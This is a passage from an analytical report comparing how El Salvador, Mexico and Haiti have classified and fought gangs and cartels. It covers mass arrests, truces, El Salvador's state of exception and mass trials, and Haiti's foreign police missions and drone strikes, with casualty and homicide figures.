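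The evidence on force is better, and most of it concerns who was targeted. Removing leaders increased killings for at least several months in the places researchers studied, and crackdowns in towns with a cooperative mayor set off fights between rivals. There is much less evidence that the presence of soldiers alone increased murders, though it probably increased abuse. Sheinbaum's record suggests that a government can make many arrests while murders fall. It does not show that the arrests caused the fall, because no study has yet compared places with more arrests to places with fewer, the way Dell compared towns.

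The crime label did help in one practical way, by giving courts and the human rights commission a standard for judging soldiers, which the commission used after Tlatlaya. But treating cartels as a police problem also means investigating what they do, and Mexico rarely did. Of the 43,128 missing people whose records were complete enough for a search, only 3,869 had an investigation file in March 2026, according to Uno TV's *Gobierno actualiza cifra de desaparecidos* (2026). The lack of files for the other 39,259 is evidence against the claim that Mexico tried policing and found it too weak.

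## El Salvador, 1992 to 2026: from policing gangs to emergency rule

Mexico never changed its label for the cartels, but El Salvador's Supreme Court ruled in August 2015 that the country's two largest gangs, MS-13 and 18th Street, were terrorist groups. The state did not take back the neighbourhoods they controlled until 2022. This seven-year delay suggests that the right label does not necessarily bring the right response.

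### From Los Angeles to San Salvador

Civil war in the 1980s drove thousands of Salvadorans to Los Angeles, where other immigrants' gangs harassed many of their teenage children. Some of the teenagers formed Mara Salvatrucha (MS-13), and others joined 18th Street, an existing Mexican gang. *Gangs, labor mobility, and development* (Melnikov, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi, 2025) describes MS-13 as a self-defence group known at first for cannabis and heavy metal. Both gangs split into neighbourhood cells called cliques and fought each other over territory, like the turf gangs in the first of Sullivan's three generations.

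The war ended in 1992 with a peace agreement that required an entirely new police force. That force was still taking shape in 1996, when the United States made it easier to deport immigrants with criminal records. More than 500 Salvadoran gang members arrived in the first wave. They had no record in El Salvador, so they went free, and most returned to the towns where they were born. Local authorities estimated that at least 20,000 people had joined the two gangs by the end of the year. A few hundred newcomers could hardly have recruited that many, so existing youth gangs probably changed their names and loyalties.

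The deportees' return to their birthplaces let researchers measure their effect. Using the timing of the deportations, the deportees' birthplaces and the location of gangs in the United States, Sviatschi (2022) found in *Spreading Gangs* that deportations raised homicides, gang activity, and the recruitment and emigration of children. An earlier version (2021) lists extortion and drug trafficking among the crimes that increased. Crimes unrelated to gangs did not change, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. This is evidence against a general postwar breakdown as the cause, since that should have raised other crimes too.

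Children who may never have joined a gang were also harmed. Sviatschi (2019), in *US Criminal Deportations and Human Capital in Central America*, found that people who were children near the gang leaders ended up with less schooling than those who were already over 16 when the law passed. Researchers wrote on the political science site Good Authority that, across countries, about two more people per 100,000 are murdered when a country receives 10 deported convicts per 100,000 residents.

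However, the deportations did not make El Salvador violent. *The MS-13 gang, born in Los Angeles, deported to El Salvador* (2024), a post on the blog Working Immigrants, gives a murder rate of 139 per 100,000 for 1995, the year before the law. Salvadoran counts from the 1990s are unreliable, but nobody doubts that the rate was very high. Sviatschi's work explains where the gangs took hold better than it explains the national murder rate.

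### Life inside the borders

By 1999, the gangs had set up checkpoints around their neighbourhoods. Lookouts, some barely eight years old, demanded identity cards, which show the holder's address. Anyone from a rival gang's area risked being killed as a spy.

Melnikov and colleagues measured how much gang control harmed residents of San Salvador, the capital. Using a newspaper's 2015 map of gang territory, which closely matched a police map, they compared people just inside the borders with people just outside. Their data on living conditions came from the 2007 census and their own 2019 survey. Many borders followed large roads, and households on the two sides were alike in the 1992 census, before the gangs came.

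By 2019, households in gang territory had about $350 a month less income than households 50 metres away on the other side of the border, in a sample where the average was $625. Residents of gang territory were also 12 percentage points less likely to work for a firm with at least 100 employees. Extortion does not explain the gap, because the gangs extorted people on both sides equally. Schools and clinics were no worse in gang territory, and people moving across the borders could account for at most 14 percent of the gap.

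The main reason seems to be that residents could not safely commute. They were 50 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to work in gang territory. Mobile phone data showed that they travelled just as far, but mostly inside gang territory, while the better jobs opened elsewhere.

A survey by the national small-business council found that 79 percent of firms paid extortion. Infobae's *El Salvador* (2026) reported that victims of one MS-13 clique told a court they had paid between $40 and $10,000 a month. Yet an ordinary gang member earned at most $15 a week, so the gangs were poor compared with the Zetas or the Knights Templar.

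The gangs let teachers, doctors and road crews into their neighbourhoods but tried to keep the police out. Under the military definition of insurgency, they had nullified the state's control over policing, and they left its other services alone because they benefited from them. A party that wanted to campaign in a gang neighbourhood had to deal with the gang, which could also use violence to deliver votes.

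### Mass arrests and the prisons

President Francisco Flores announced *mano dura*, or "iron fist", in July 2003, eight months before a presidential election. Soldiers joined the police on raids. In October the legislature passed a temporary law that made gang membership a crime and let police treat tattoos and hand signs as evidence. The Supreme Court struck the law down in April 2004, but legislators quickly passed a similar one. That August, Flores's successor, Antonio Saca, launched "super" *mano dura*.

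Police made about 19,000 arrests in roughly the first year, and judges released around nine in ten of those arrested, mostly for lack of evidence. Murders rose from about 2,200 in 2003 (36 per 100,000 people) to more than 3,900 in 2006 (about 65 per 100,000). The raids did not prevent this increase, though they may not have caused it.

The prisons probably did more to help the gangs. To stop inmates from killing one another, the authorities gave each gang its own prisons. This brought together clique leaders from all over the country, who had time to talk and mobile phones for giving orders. MS-13 developed a national leadership, the *ranfla*, and both gangs made extortion more systematic. A court found that one MS-13 leader held in Ciudad Barrios prison had ordered murders by telephone in 2013 and 2016, according to Infobae's *El Salvador* (2026).

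### The truce of 2012

President Mauricio Funes sent more soldiers to patrol with the police in 2009. In 2010 gang members burned a bus with its passengers inside, and the legislature banned the gangs by name. The murder rate in 2011 was still about 70 per 100,000 people.

The security minister, General David Munguía Payés, then tried bargaining. In March 2012 the government moved about 30 gang leaders from a maximum-security prison to more comfortable prisons, and the leaders ordered their members to stop killing. Murders dropped within days from about 14 a day to fewer than six. The murder rate was about 41 per 100,000 people in 2012 and roughly the same in 2013. Officials at first denied negotiating and gave the credit to a bishop and a former guerrilla who had acted as go-betweens.

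Extortion continued, and critics suspected the gangs of hiding bodies. The gangs also learned that the government would reward them for committing fewer murders, which gave them leverage when they threatened to commit more.

The truce was the clearest evidence so far of how well organized the gangs were, because prisoners had more than halved the country's murders by giving an order. Gang leaders could also order killings. Prosecutors later described "open valves", periods when MS-13's leaders authorized members to kill rivals, suspected traitors, civilians and police, according to Infobae's *Justicia de El Salvador condena a 200 pandilleros de la MS-13* (2026). Speaking with one voice and keeping an agreement are among the signs of organization that courts look for in an armed conflict, but the truce doesn't show whether the violence met the other test, intensity.

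In May 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a military officer could not be security minister. Munguía Payés's successors had little interest in a truce that voters disliked, and it fell apart over the following year. The murder rate passed 60 per 100,000 people in 2014. President Salvador Sánchez Cerén, elected that year, refused to negotiate and sent the gang leaders back to maximum security in early 2015. In 2023 a court sentenced Munguía Payés to 18 years in prison over the truce and Funes, who had fled to Nicaragua, to 14 years.

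### The peak and the terrorism ruling

El Salvador had 6,656 murders in 2015, about 103 per 100,000 people. Gang members killed dozens of police officers and soldiers, often at home and off duty. That July they shut down much of the capital's bus service by murdering drivers. Police killings of suspects also rose. In March, officers shot eight people dead at a farm called San Blas, and the online newspaper El Faro later found evidence that the officers had executed some of the victims.

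On 24 August 2015 the Supreme Court's constitutional judges, ruling on challenges to a 2006 anti-terrorism law, held that MS-13, 18th Street and any other gang that tries to take over state powers are terrorist groups. They cited the gangs' hold on territory and their attacks on the authorities and on citizens' basic rights. The judges looked at what the gangs did, much as Bunker had proposed for the cartels, whereas Mexico's attorney general had refused to call the Juárez car bomb terrorism because the cartels had economic motives.

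Prosecutors could now charge gang members with terrorism, but many kept using an older offence, "illicit groups". Ordinary members convicted of it faced three to five years in prison until March 2022, according to Infobae's *Tribunal salvadoreño impone penas de hasta 60 años a 129 integrantes* (2026). The ruling did not change when police could shoot, though officers may have read it as encouragement.

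Murders fell afterwards, to about 81 per 100,000 people in 2016 and 51 in 2018. It is hard to credit the ruling for that, because the gangs announced their own ceasefire in March 2016, and the next month the government isolated their leaders and moved to block phone signals at the prisons. The gangs' borders in San Salvador did not change.

### The alleged deals under Bukele

Nayib Bukele became president in June 2019 and announced a security plan called Territorial Control. The murder rate fell to about 36 per 100,000 people that year and 18 in 2021.

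In September 2020 El Faro published prison records and intelligence reports that described officials meeting MS-13 leaders in prison. It reported that the officials had offered better conditions in return for fewer murders and help in the 2021 legislative elections. The US Treasury made a similar accusation in December 2021, when it imposed sanctions on the director of prisons, Osiris Luna, and another official, Carlos Marroquín. Bukele denies any deal.

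The pattern of murders fits the accusation but does not prove it. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, found in 2020 that murders had fallen both inside and outside the municipalities the plan prioritized. It thought an informal understanding with the gangs might be part of the reason.

Bukele's party won a large majority in 2021. On its first day in session, the new legislature removed all five constitutional judges and the attorney general, whose staff had been investigating the alleged negotiations.

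Between 25 and 27 March 2022, the gangs killed 87 people. In May, El Faro published recordings in which a man it identified as Marroquín told a gang contact that MS-13 had carried out the killings because the government had broken its agreement with the gang by arresting some members. If the recordings are genuine, MS-13 was using what Lessing calls violent lobbying to restore a deal, and it badly misjudged Bukele.

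### The state of exception

On 27 March the legislature declared a 30-day state of exception, which it has extended every month since. Diario Digital Cronio reported in *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) that the latest extension, the 57th, passed by 57 votes to one and lasts until 26 December 2026.

The decree suspends the right to a defence during detention, the 72-hour limit on holding a suspect before a judge sees the case, and the privacy of letters and calls. It has much greater effect in combination with other changes to the law:

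- Since March 2022 an ordinary gang member has faced 20 to 30 years in prison for membership alone, and a leader 40 to 45.
- In July 2023 the legislature let prosecutors group defendants by gang or territory and try them together. It also raised the penalty for leaders to between 45 and 60 years, according to Infobae's *Justicia salvadoreña sentencia a 26 cabecillas y prepara más de 480 juicios* (2026). These collective cases can stay open for two years while prosecutors add charges.
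- By August 2026 legislators had amended article 27 of the constitution to allow life sentences for murderers and members of terrorist groups, a category that includes the gangs. The penalty covers collaborators and can apply from the age of 12, Infobae's *El Salvador* (2026) reported, although courts must review each sentence after a minimum term.

In July 2025 the legislature passed another constitutional amendment, unrelated to gangs, that abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term to six years. Bukele had already won re-election in 2024, after judges his party had appointed ruled that a constitutional ban on consecutive terms did not stop him from running.

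### What happened to murder

The murder rate fell from 7.8 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 1.3 in 2025, according to government figures that the Bulgarian daily Сега cited from the Guardian in *В Ел Салвадор започна най-масовият процес срещу престъпна банда*. By late November 2026, the government had counted 1,377 days without a homicide since Bukele took office, 1,263 of them under the state of emergency. By that count, about three in four days since the emergency began in March 2022 had no homicides, compared with one in nine earlier in his presidency.

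The official count leaves out people killed by the police or army in what the government calls confrontations, as well as deaths in prison. It has also excluded bodies found in hidden graves, many of which may date from earlier years. Critics are right to object, because the government should not decide which deaths to count when it publishes daily totals of zero.

However, the omissions cannot account for most of the fall. Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a legal aid group, had counted at least 580 deaths in custody by October 2026, or about 127 a year, according to Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026). If every one were a murder, which is unlikely because some prisoners died of illness, the rate would rise by about two, to a little over three. Hidden graves and police shootings would add more, but returning the rate even to its 2022 level would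 take hundreds of unreported killings a year.

More than four-fifths of the total decline in the homicide rate came before the emergency, which is a bigger problem for the government's account. The rate fell from about 103 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 18 in 2021.

The gangs lost their territory during the emergency. Melnikov and colleagues write that the police had repeatedly tried to regain control of gang neighbourhoods but succeeded only in 2022. The peace before then may have depended on gang leaders' orders, and a peace of that kind would have left the gangs' checkpoints in place.

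Lessing's theory implies that a crackdown on quiet and violent gangs alike should give both more reason to fight, but the Salvadoran gangs hardly fought back. He assumes that a group survives the crackdown and can frighten officials into easing it. The Salvadoran police arrested tens of thousands of people within months, which left few gang members free to do so. The gangs were also much poorer than Mexican cartels and had far fewer military weapons.

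Removing cartel leaders in Mexico set off fights over their territory. El Salvador avoided this because its police arrested the rank and file of every gang at about the same time, leaving no rival to move in.

### Who is in prison

By late November 2026 the authorities had detained 93,694 people, about one in 65 Salvadorans, and had convicted just over 12,500, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026). Bukele has said that 8,000 innocent people have been released. That leaves about 73,000 people, most of them presumably still waiting for a verdict.

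A mass trial of 485 alleged MS-13 leaders ended in July after three months of virtual hearings. *A mass trial of MS-13 gang members in El Salvador wraps up* (ABC News, 2026) reported that prosecutors brought 14,420 charges for crimes committed between 2012 and 2022, including 444 killings. They played recordings of calls in which leaders allegedly ordered murders, and 17 former gang members testified in exchange for leniency. The charges include rebellion, according to Swissinfo's *Con un pedido de miles de años de cárcel termina el juicio*, so the state is using a criminal court to accuse gang leaders of something close to insurgency.

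There is a reasonable argument for trying leaders together, because they gave orders as a group, but it is much weaker for the lowest ranks. In another case that July, a court convicted 200 members of one clique. Of these, 166 were *paros* or collaborators, the lowest ranks, and they received 25 to 30 years each. Some people in these ranks ran errands for a gang because it would have killed them for refusing. Melnikov and colleagues write that the gangs coerced as well as enticed children into serving as lookouts.

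The evidence can also be thin. Prosecutors won convictions against 52 alleged MS-13 members in Soyapango, near the capital, based partly on interpretations of their tattoos and pictures on their phones, according to the press release *Seis cabecillas y 46 pandilleros más* (Chávez, 2026). Police also relied on tattoos in 2003, but judges released most of those suspects.

On 1 December 2026 another court opened a larger trial, of 563 alleged members of 18th Street, known in El Salvador as Barrio 18. Prosecutors want life sentences, according to The Rio Times' *El Salvador Reports 164 Gang Convictions* (2026).

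### The government's case and its critics'

The emergency remains popular, and the government's best argument for it is the number of lives at stake. El Salvador had more than 60,000 murders between 2003 and 2021, under presidents who tried raids, then a truce, then raids again. Official figures imply about a thousand fewer murders a year than even in 2021, a reduction roughly eight times the number of deaths recorded in custody each year. People in former gang neighbourhoods can also cross the road to look for work, though new research is needed to show how much of the $350 gap has closed.

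Officials say they still need the emergency because gang members abroad send orders through encrypted apps and young people are forming new groups. Canal 12's *Análisis de prórroga al régimen de excepción* (2026) reported that they also warn of drug sales by people with no visible link to a gang. Most countries treat these as ordinary police problems, and they hardly justify an emergency in a country with a murder rate of 1.3. The government also treats the low murder rate as proof that the emergency works and any remaining crime as proof that it must continue, reasoning that would never allow it to end. A criminologist told Canal 12 that the people already detained would stay in prison if the emergency were lifted, which weakens the fear that ending it would put the gangs back on the streets.

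Human rights groups had recorded more than 6,400 complaints by June 2026, according to 14ymedio's *Condenan a 254 pandilleros a penas de 85 años de cárcel* (2026), and some accuse the government of crimes against humanity. Socorro Jurídico Humanitario says that 94 percent of the dead it has counted had no gang profile. That share may be too high, because the families of gang members have less reason to ask for its help. But Bukele himself has said that 8,000 of those detained were innocent, which is about one in twelve, and his figure covers only mistakes the government has admitted.

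Human Rights Watch called the mass trials "a mockery of justice" in October and cited a judgment that convicted more than 120 people and acquitted nobody. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a regional watchdog, wants the state of exception to end. Critics will struggle most to show that a narrower campaign would have freed the neighbourhoods from the gangs, because no earlier one had. But the government has not shown that it needed to keep tens of thousands of people in prison for years without a verdict once the gangs had lost their territory.

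### Label, capacity or bargaining?

| Years | Official view of the gangs | Main policy | Murders per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | Criminals | Mass arrests, soldiers on raids | 36 to 65 |
| 2012–2013 | Criminals, banned by name | Truce | About 41 |
| 2015–2018 | Terrorists from August 2015 | Raids, isolation of leaders | 103 to 51 |
| 2019–2021 | Terrorists | Territorial Control, alleged deals | 36 to 18 |
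| 2022–2025 | Terrorists | State of exception | 7.8 to 1.3 |

Salvadoran officials had early evidence of the threat. The checkpoints were in place by 1999, and the 2012 truce showed that the gangs' leaders could command their members across the country. If the 2022 response was the first to match the threat, officials took between ten and 23 years to recognise it, far longer than in Mexico.

Little evidence suggests that the crime label held officials back during that time. Flores called the gangs criminals and still sent soldiers and made mass arrests. Officials came closest to a classification error in the prisons, where they treated the gangs as a danger to other inmates and overlooked what gang leaders could do together. They made that mistake because they wanted to prevent riots, and they might have made it even if they had labelled the gangs terrorists.

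Weak police capacity best explains the early years. The police force was still being built, had no rural units until 2004, and faced gangs with years of practice in holding territory. During *mano dura*, the police could arrest thousands of people but could rarely prove a case against them.

Bargaining explains more of the later delay. A government that negotiates with gang leaders already knows how powerful they are, but parties that needed the gangs' help at elections had a reason not to destroy them. The truce put off a confrontation for about two years. If the allegations against Bukele's officials are true, he also put one off, for almost three years.

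The 2015 ruling is the closest thing to a test of whether earlier recognition would have changed the response. The judges gave the gangs a more serious label, but the police still could not take back the neighbourhoods the gangs held. In 2022 the government had long sentences for membership and courts that no longer released most suspects, and from early 2023 it also had a new prison built for 40,000 people. Flores had wanted some of those powers in 2003, but the Supreme Court stopped him. A president who recognised the threat earlier would also have had to remove the judges to get the results of 2022 by the same means. A slower campaign, with better detectives and no phones in the prisons, might have worked without removing them, but no Salvadoran government sustained one long enough to test it.

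## Haiti, 2004 to 2026: foreign police missions and the rise of the gangs

El Salvador's presidents could use soldiers, prisons and courts against the gangs. Haiti disbanded its army in 1995 and began to rebuild it only in 2017. Its police force was small and underfunded, and many officers were gang accomplices. Any response larger than a police raid therefore depended on foreign governments, which had to agree on how to classify the gangs and who would pay to fight them.

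### Soldiers in Cité Soleil

UN peacekeepers arrived in June 2004, after a rebellion drove out President Jean-Bertrand Aristide. The gangs they faced had grown out of the *chimères*, small armed groups that Aristide's party backed in the late 1990s, according to International Crisis Group's *Haïti : démanteler l’alliance meurtrière des gangs* (2025). Several of these gangs held parts of Cité Soleil, a very poor seaside district of the capital, Port-au-Prince.

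On 6 July 2005 hundreds of peacekeepers entered the district to get a gang leader, Emmanuel "Dread" Wilmé. They killed him and fired about 22,000 rounds among thin-walled houses, according to a US embassy cable. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières treated more than two dozen people for gunshot wounds that day, most of them women and children. The UN accepted that its troops might have killed civilians, but nobody established how many. Residents put the dead at more than twenty.

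René Préval, who became president in 2006, first tried to persuade the gangs to disarm. Kidnappings continued, and by the end of the year he was backing new raids. After one on 22 December, residents again reported more civilian deaths than the UN did. In early 2007 the peacekeepers began to seize and hold buildings that the gangs used as strongpoints, and within weeks most of the gang leaders had fled or were in jail. Police returned to the district, and kidnappings fell. The International Crisis Group credits the campaign with containing gang violence to some extent.

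The UN had used soldiers against Haitian gangs, with some success, sixteen years before it approved a force of Kenyan police. It had around 7,000 soldiers in the country and did not need to call anyone an insurgent. It also did not declare an armed conflict, so its troops should have fired only to protect life, which is hard to reconcile with the 22,000 rounds they fired.

The mission stayed for thirteen years and left in 2017 with a terrible reputation. Haitians accused its members of sexual abuse in hundreds of cases, and poor sanitation at a base of Nepalese peacekeepers started a cholera epidemic that killed thousands. Many people were glad to see the soldiers go, but the police could not replace them. Any government that later thought of sending troops had to consider the mission's reputation.

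### Gangs that worked for politicians

Haitian leaders had paid armed men for decades. François Duvalier used hired thugs to win the 1957 presidential election and then turned them into a militia, the Tonton Macoutes. In the early 2000s politicians and business owners began using gangs to frighten opponents, deliver votes, guard companies and attack competitors.

The massacre at La Saline shows how close the connection between gangs and officials could be. On 13 November 2018, days before a large protest against government corruption, gunmen attacked this poor neighbourhood near the port, where the opposition was strong. UN investigators verified 26 deaths, and a Haitian human rights group counted 71. In December 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on three men over the massacre. One was Jimmy Chérizier, known as Barbecue, a serving police officer at the time of the attack. The others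 were a senior interior ministry official and President Jovenel Moïse's representative in the region, whom the Treasury accused of supplying the gangs with weapons. The court case was still stalled in late 2026, according to Al Momento's *ONU* (2026).

If the Treasury was right, treating the La Saline gangs as a police problem meant leaving them to a police force one of whose officers had planned the killings, and to a government whose officials had armed the killers. A more serious label would not have helped much, because the same officials would have had to apply it.

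### The G9 and the fuel terminal

In June 2020 Chérizier announced an alliance of nine gangs, the G9. A member of the government's disarmament commission said the commission had encouraged the gangs to unite because that would make them easier to talk to. A rival alliance, the Gpèp, formed around another gang leader, Gabriel Jean Pierre.

On 7 July 2021 a group of mostly Colombian gunmen murdered Moïse at his home. The gangs did not kill him, but they gained the most from his death, taking more territory, recruits and weapons while politicians fought over the succession. The International Crisis Group believes this is when the gangs, which powerful people had used as tools, became an independent force.

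That October the G9 blocked the Varreux terminal, which handles most of Haiti's fuel, and Chérizier demanded the resignation of the acting prime minister, Ariel Henry. The blockade lasted about three weeks. In September 2022, after Henry announced an end to fuel subsidies, the G9 blocked the terminal again, this time for almost two months. Hospitals cut services, clean water ran short, and cholera came back.

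Chérizier was using the fuel shortage to remove a head of government. That is hard to describe as business, since a gang that wants to sell or tax fuel does better when the trucks are moving. It resembles what Lessing calls violent lobbying, though Escobar only wanted to change a law. It also meets the military definition of insurgency, because for weeks the state could not supply its own capital.

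In October 2022 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the gang leader Jimmy Chérizier for threatening Haiti's peace, security and stability. The same month Prime Minister Ariel Henry asked other countries to send a specialized armed force.

### A police mission against Viv Ansanm

Approving a mission took a year, largely because no country wanted to lead it. The United States had hoped that Canada would, but Canada declined. In July 2023 Kenya offered a thousand police officers, and on 2 October the Security Council authorized the Multinational Security Support mission, with a planned strength of 2,500. The mission was to support the Haitian police in operations against gangs and help guard roads and important sites. Because it was not a UN peacekeeping mission, it depended on donations.

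In January 2024 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that Kenya's government could send soldiers abroad but could send police only to a country that had a reciprocal agreement with Kenya. Henry then flew to Nairobi to sign one.

The G9 and the Gpèp had fought each other for years, though even then their leaders used mediators to divide up contested areas and save men and money. By late 2023 they were merging into a single coalition, Viv Ansanm (Creole for "living together"). On 29 February 2024, while Henry was still abroad, the gangs began attacking targets across Port-au-Prince, including police stations and the airport. They also broke open the capital's two largest prisons, from which more than 4,000 inmates escaped. Chérizier threatened civil war unless Henry resigned. With the airport shut, Henry could not get home, and within two weeks he agreed to step down.

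The first Kenyan police landed on 25 June, nearly four months after the siege began, under a mandate the Council had written before the siege. The table compares the foreign force with the territory the gangs held.

| Date | Planned force | Actual force | Share of the capital under gang control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 2,500 | None | About 80% |
| July–September 2024 | 2,500 | About 400 | 85% |
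| Late 2025 | 5,500 | 980 | 90% |
| November–December 2026 | 5,500 | 2,181 | Over 80% |

The first two estimates of gang control come from McLeod's *UN reports surge in violence as gangs tighten control in Haiti*. All the estimates should be treated as rough, since nobody explains whether a street counts as controlled when a gang taxes it or only when police cannot enter. In April 2026 the Haitian police, who had a reason to prefer a lower number, put gang control at just over 70 percent, according to a Bulgarian summary of an Associated Press report. The Associated Press' *First foreign troop in new gang suppression force lands in Haiti* (2026) gave 90 percent the same month.

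The estimates also hide some success against the gangs. In the third quarter of 2025, the gangs gained no ground in the capital and lost some neighbourhoods, according to *Gang violence in Haiti continues to spread beyond the capital* (2025) by BINUH, the UN's political office in Haiti. But they spread into the rural departments of Artibonite and Centre, where a force based in the capital could do little to stop them. Gangs from Port-au-Prince did this partly by setting up or taking over local cells and sending them weapons, men and money, according to *Brokers and Patrons* (2026) by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research group in Geneva.

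The mission never had enough money to reach its planned size. In late 2025, *Kenyan police arrive in Haiti in first deployment since UN expands mandate* (Isaac and Morland) reported that the mission needed an estimated $800 million a year and that its trust fund had received $113 million in all. The United States said it had separately spent more than a billion dollars on meals, housing, vehicles and medical care, but that it would no longer pay most of the cost.

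### Resolution 2793

On 30 September 2025 the Security Council replaced the mission with the Gang Suppression Force. Twelve members voted for Resolution 2793, and China, Russia and Pakistan abstained. The new force could have up to 5,500 soldiers and police, plus 50 civilians, more than twice the size of the old one.

The larger change was that the new force may plan and carry out its own operations against gangs, based on its own intelligence, with or without the Haitian police. The Kenyan-led mission existed to support the police. The new force may also arrest and detain people as an exceptional, temporary measure. The 2023 resolution had also allowed exceptional arrests in support of the police, so the Associated Press probably overstated the difference when it reported that the earlier force had no power of arrest.

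The Council also created a UN support office to supply the force with food, fuel, transport and medical care. UN members pay for the office through their compulsory dues, which solved part of the money problem, but each country still decides whether to send troops.

The resolution did not declare an armed conflict. The force has soldiers and an aggressive name, but it must follow human rights law, the same standard that applied to the Kenyan police.

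The force deployed slowly. In January 2026 its head, Jack Christofides, expected the first contingents in April and the rest by October, according to Diario Libre's *Fuerza contra pandillas afirma que ya opera en Haití para apoyar seguridad* (2026). A team from Chad arrived around 1 April, and by then governments had offered more than the 5,500 people required. But on 22 November the force had only 2,181 people from seven countries, 40 percent of its authorized strength, according to Infobae's *El Salvador refuerza su presencia en la ofensiva contra las bandas* (2026).

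Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 the Council extended the mandate by six months, to 31 March 2027, with the same three countries abstaining. The United States told the Council that the force was starting to work, opening roads and entering areas the police could not enter. China objected to relying on outside force when some Haitian police had links to the gangs. Haiti's delegation warned that taking territory was not enough if public services did not follow, according to Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU prorrogó seis meses la misión* (2026).

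### The drone strikes

In March 2025, before the new force deployed, a Haitian government task force under Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé began attacking gangs with small drones carrying explosives. It worked with Vectus Global, a private military company run by Erik Prince, who founded the security contractor Blackwater. The State Department licensed Vectus Global to export its services.

Drones killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, according to data reviewed by Human Rights Watch and quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61*. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to a gang. No court has tested whether the others did. The International Crisis Group gave a toll of just over 200 in December 2025, but that figure was probably out of date when it appeared, because UN reporting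 had already reached 547 by that September.

In September 2025 a strike hit a party in Simon Pelé, part of Cité Soleil. Published accounts differ on the date (the 20th or the 23rd), the number of deaths (13 or 15), and how many of the dead were children. This is the most closely examined strike, so the totals for the other 140 operations may also be unreliable.

GI-TOC thought the drones had tactical effects. Gang leaders had to keep moving, and their men attacked less often in daylight. But by March 2026 no major leader was dead or in custody. The leaders had dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians, which made later strikes more dangerous for people nearby.

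The strikes appear to have become less harmful to bystanders in 2026. By the UN's count, drones killed or injured 69 people unconnected to gangs in the first quarter and nine in the second. Small Wars Journal attributed all 69 casualties to a single strike, but the UN figure covers three months. In the third quarter, drone attacks killed at least four people, two of them children, and injured ten.

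Whether the strikes were lawful depends on whether the violence met the two tests for armed conflict. If it did not, police rules applied and most of the strikes were probably unlawful. Human Rights Watch calls the strikes apparently unlawful, and the UN human rights office says they could amount to targeted killings. Even in an armed conflict, the government had to call off strikes likely to do excessive harm to civilians. A strike on a party in a crowded neighbourhood would be hard to justify under either set of rules.

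Haiti meets the legal tests for armed conflict, organization and intensity, better than Mexico did in 2010. Viv Ansanm planned a joint offensive, kept agreements about territory and held most of the capital. The case for organization is still weaker than the case for intensity, because each gang kept its own leader. The fighting had displaced 1.4 million people by late 2025, and the Security Council had been dealing with it for years. In September 2025 Laurent Saint-Cyr, who headed the transitional council then governing Haiti, told the UN General Assembly that his country was at war with criminal groups, and he was probably right in law.

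### Who is killing whom

The UN counted 5,601 killings in 2024, at least 5,915 in 2025 and 4,217 in the first nine months of 2026. The figures below come from BINUH's quarterly reports, as given by Small Wars Journal for the first quarter, BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) for the second and Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* (2026) for the third. The numbers in brackets are calculated from the percentages, which cover the killed and injured together.

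| 2026 | Killed | Injured | Casualties of gang attacks | Casualties of security operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1,642 | 745 | 27% (about 640) | 69% (about 1,650) |
| April–June | 1,408 | 656 | 55% (about 1,140) | Over 40% (about 830) |
| July–September | 1,167 | 459 | Over 45% (about 730) | Over 50% (about 810) |

Deaths fell by 29 percent between the first quarter and the third, entirely because the security forces killed and injured about half as many people. Gangs harmed more people in the third quarter than in the first.

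Most of the people the security forces killed or injured were suspected gang members, but 24 percent in the first quarter and more than 16 percent in the third had no connection to a gang. The victims also included at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 whom a gang had forced to join. They died in gunfights with the security forces in August 2026 in Gressier, west of the capital. BINUH recorded 44 cases in the third quarter in which police officers allegedly executed or tried to execute someone, up from 14 in the second.

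Gang violence rose in the spring largely because gangs were fighting one another. Clashes in Cité Soleil and the nearby Cul-de-Sac plain killed 463 people between April and June. BINUH linked the fighting to the "reconfiguration and weakening" of Viv Ansanm and to pressure from the security forces elsewhere in the capital. Dell found a similar pattern after crackdowns in Mexico.

In July and August, gangs killed at least 105 residents in two attacks on Kenscoff, in the hills above the capital, including more than 36 shot in a churchyard. Gang members were also gradually returning to Bel Air and La Saline after security operations had driven them out earlier in the year. The head of BINUH, Carlos Ruiz Massieu, called for a stronger state presence in recently liberated areas, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026). In 2007, peacekeepers had provided that presence by occupying the gangs'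 strongpoints.

### Salvadoran soldiers

On 18 October 2026 gunmen ambushed four Salvadoran aviation technicians working with the Gang Suppression Force in Croix-des-Bouquets, east of the capital. The men disappeared, and a gang leader later said they were dead. Bukele sent about 2,500 soldiers to find them. As hope for the four faded, he began to talk about eradicating the gangs instead, according to ABC News' *El Salvador's Bukele makes a political gamble with a Haiti gang offensive* (2026). He faces an election in February 2027.

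Many Haitians welcomed the soldiers. Posters in Port-au-Prince showed Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the hero of Haiti's independence, with his hand on Bukele's shoulder. Isaac (2026), in *El Salvador's President sends troops to fight Haiti's street gangs*, noted that much of the footage and many of the claims of success came from Bukele himself. Isaac also quoted Jake Johnston, a researcher in Washington, who thought the State Department saw the Salvadorans as a threat to the UN-backed force it had worked to create.

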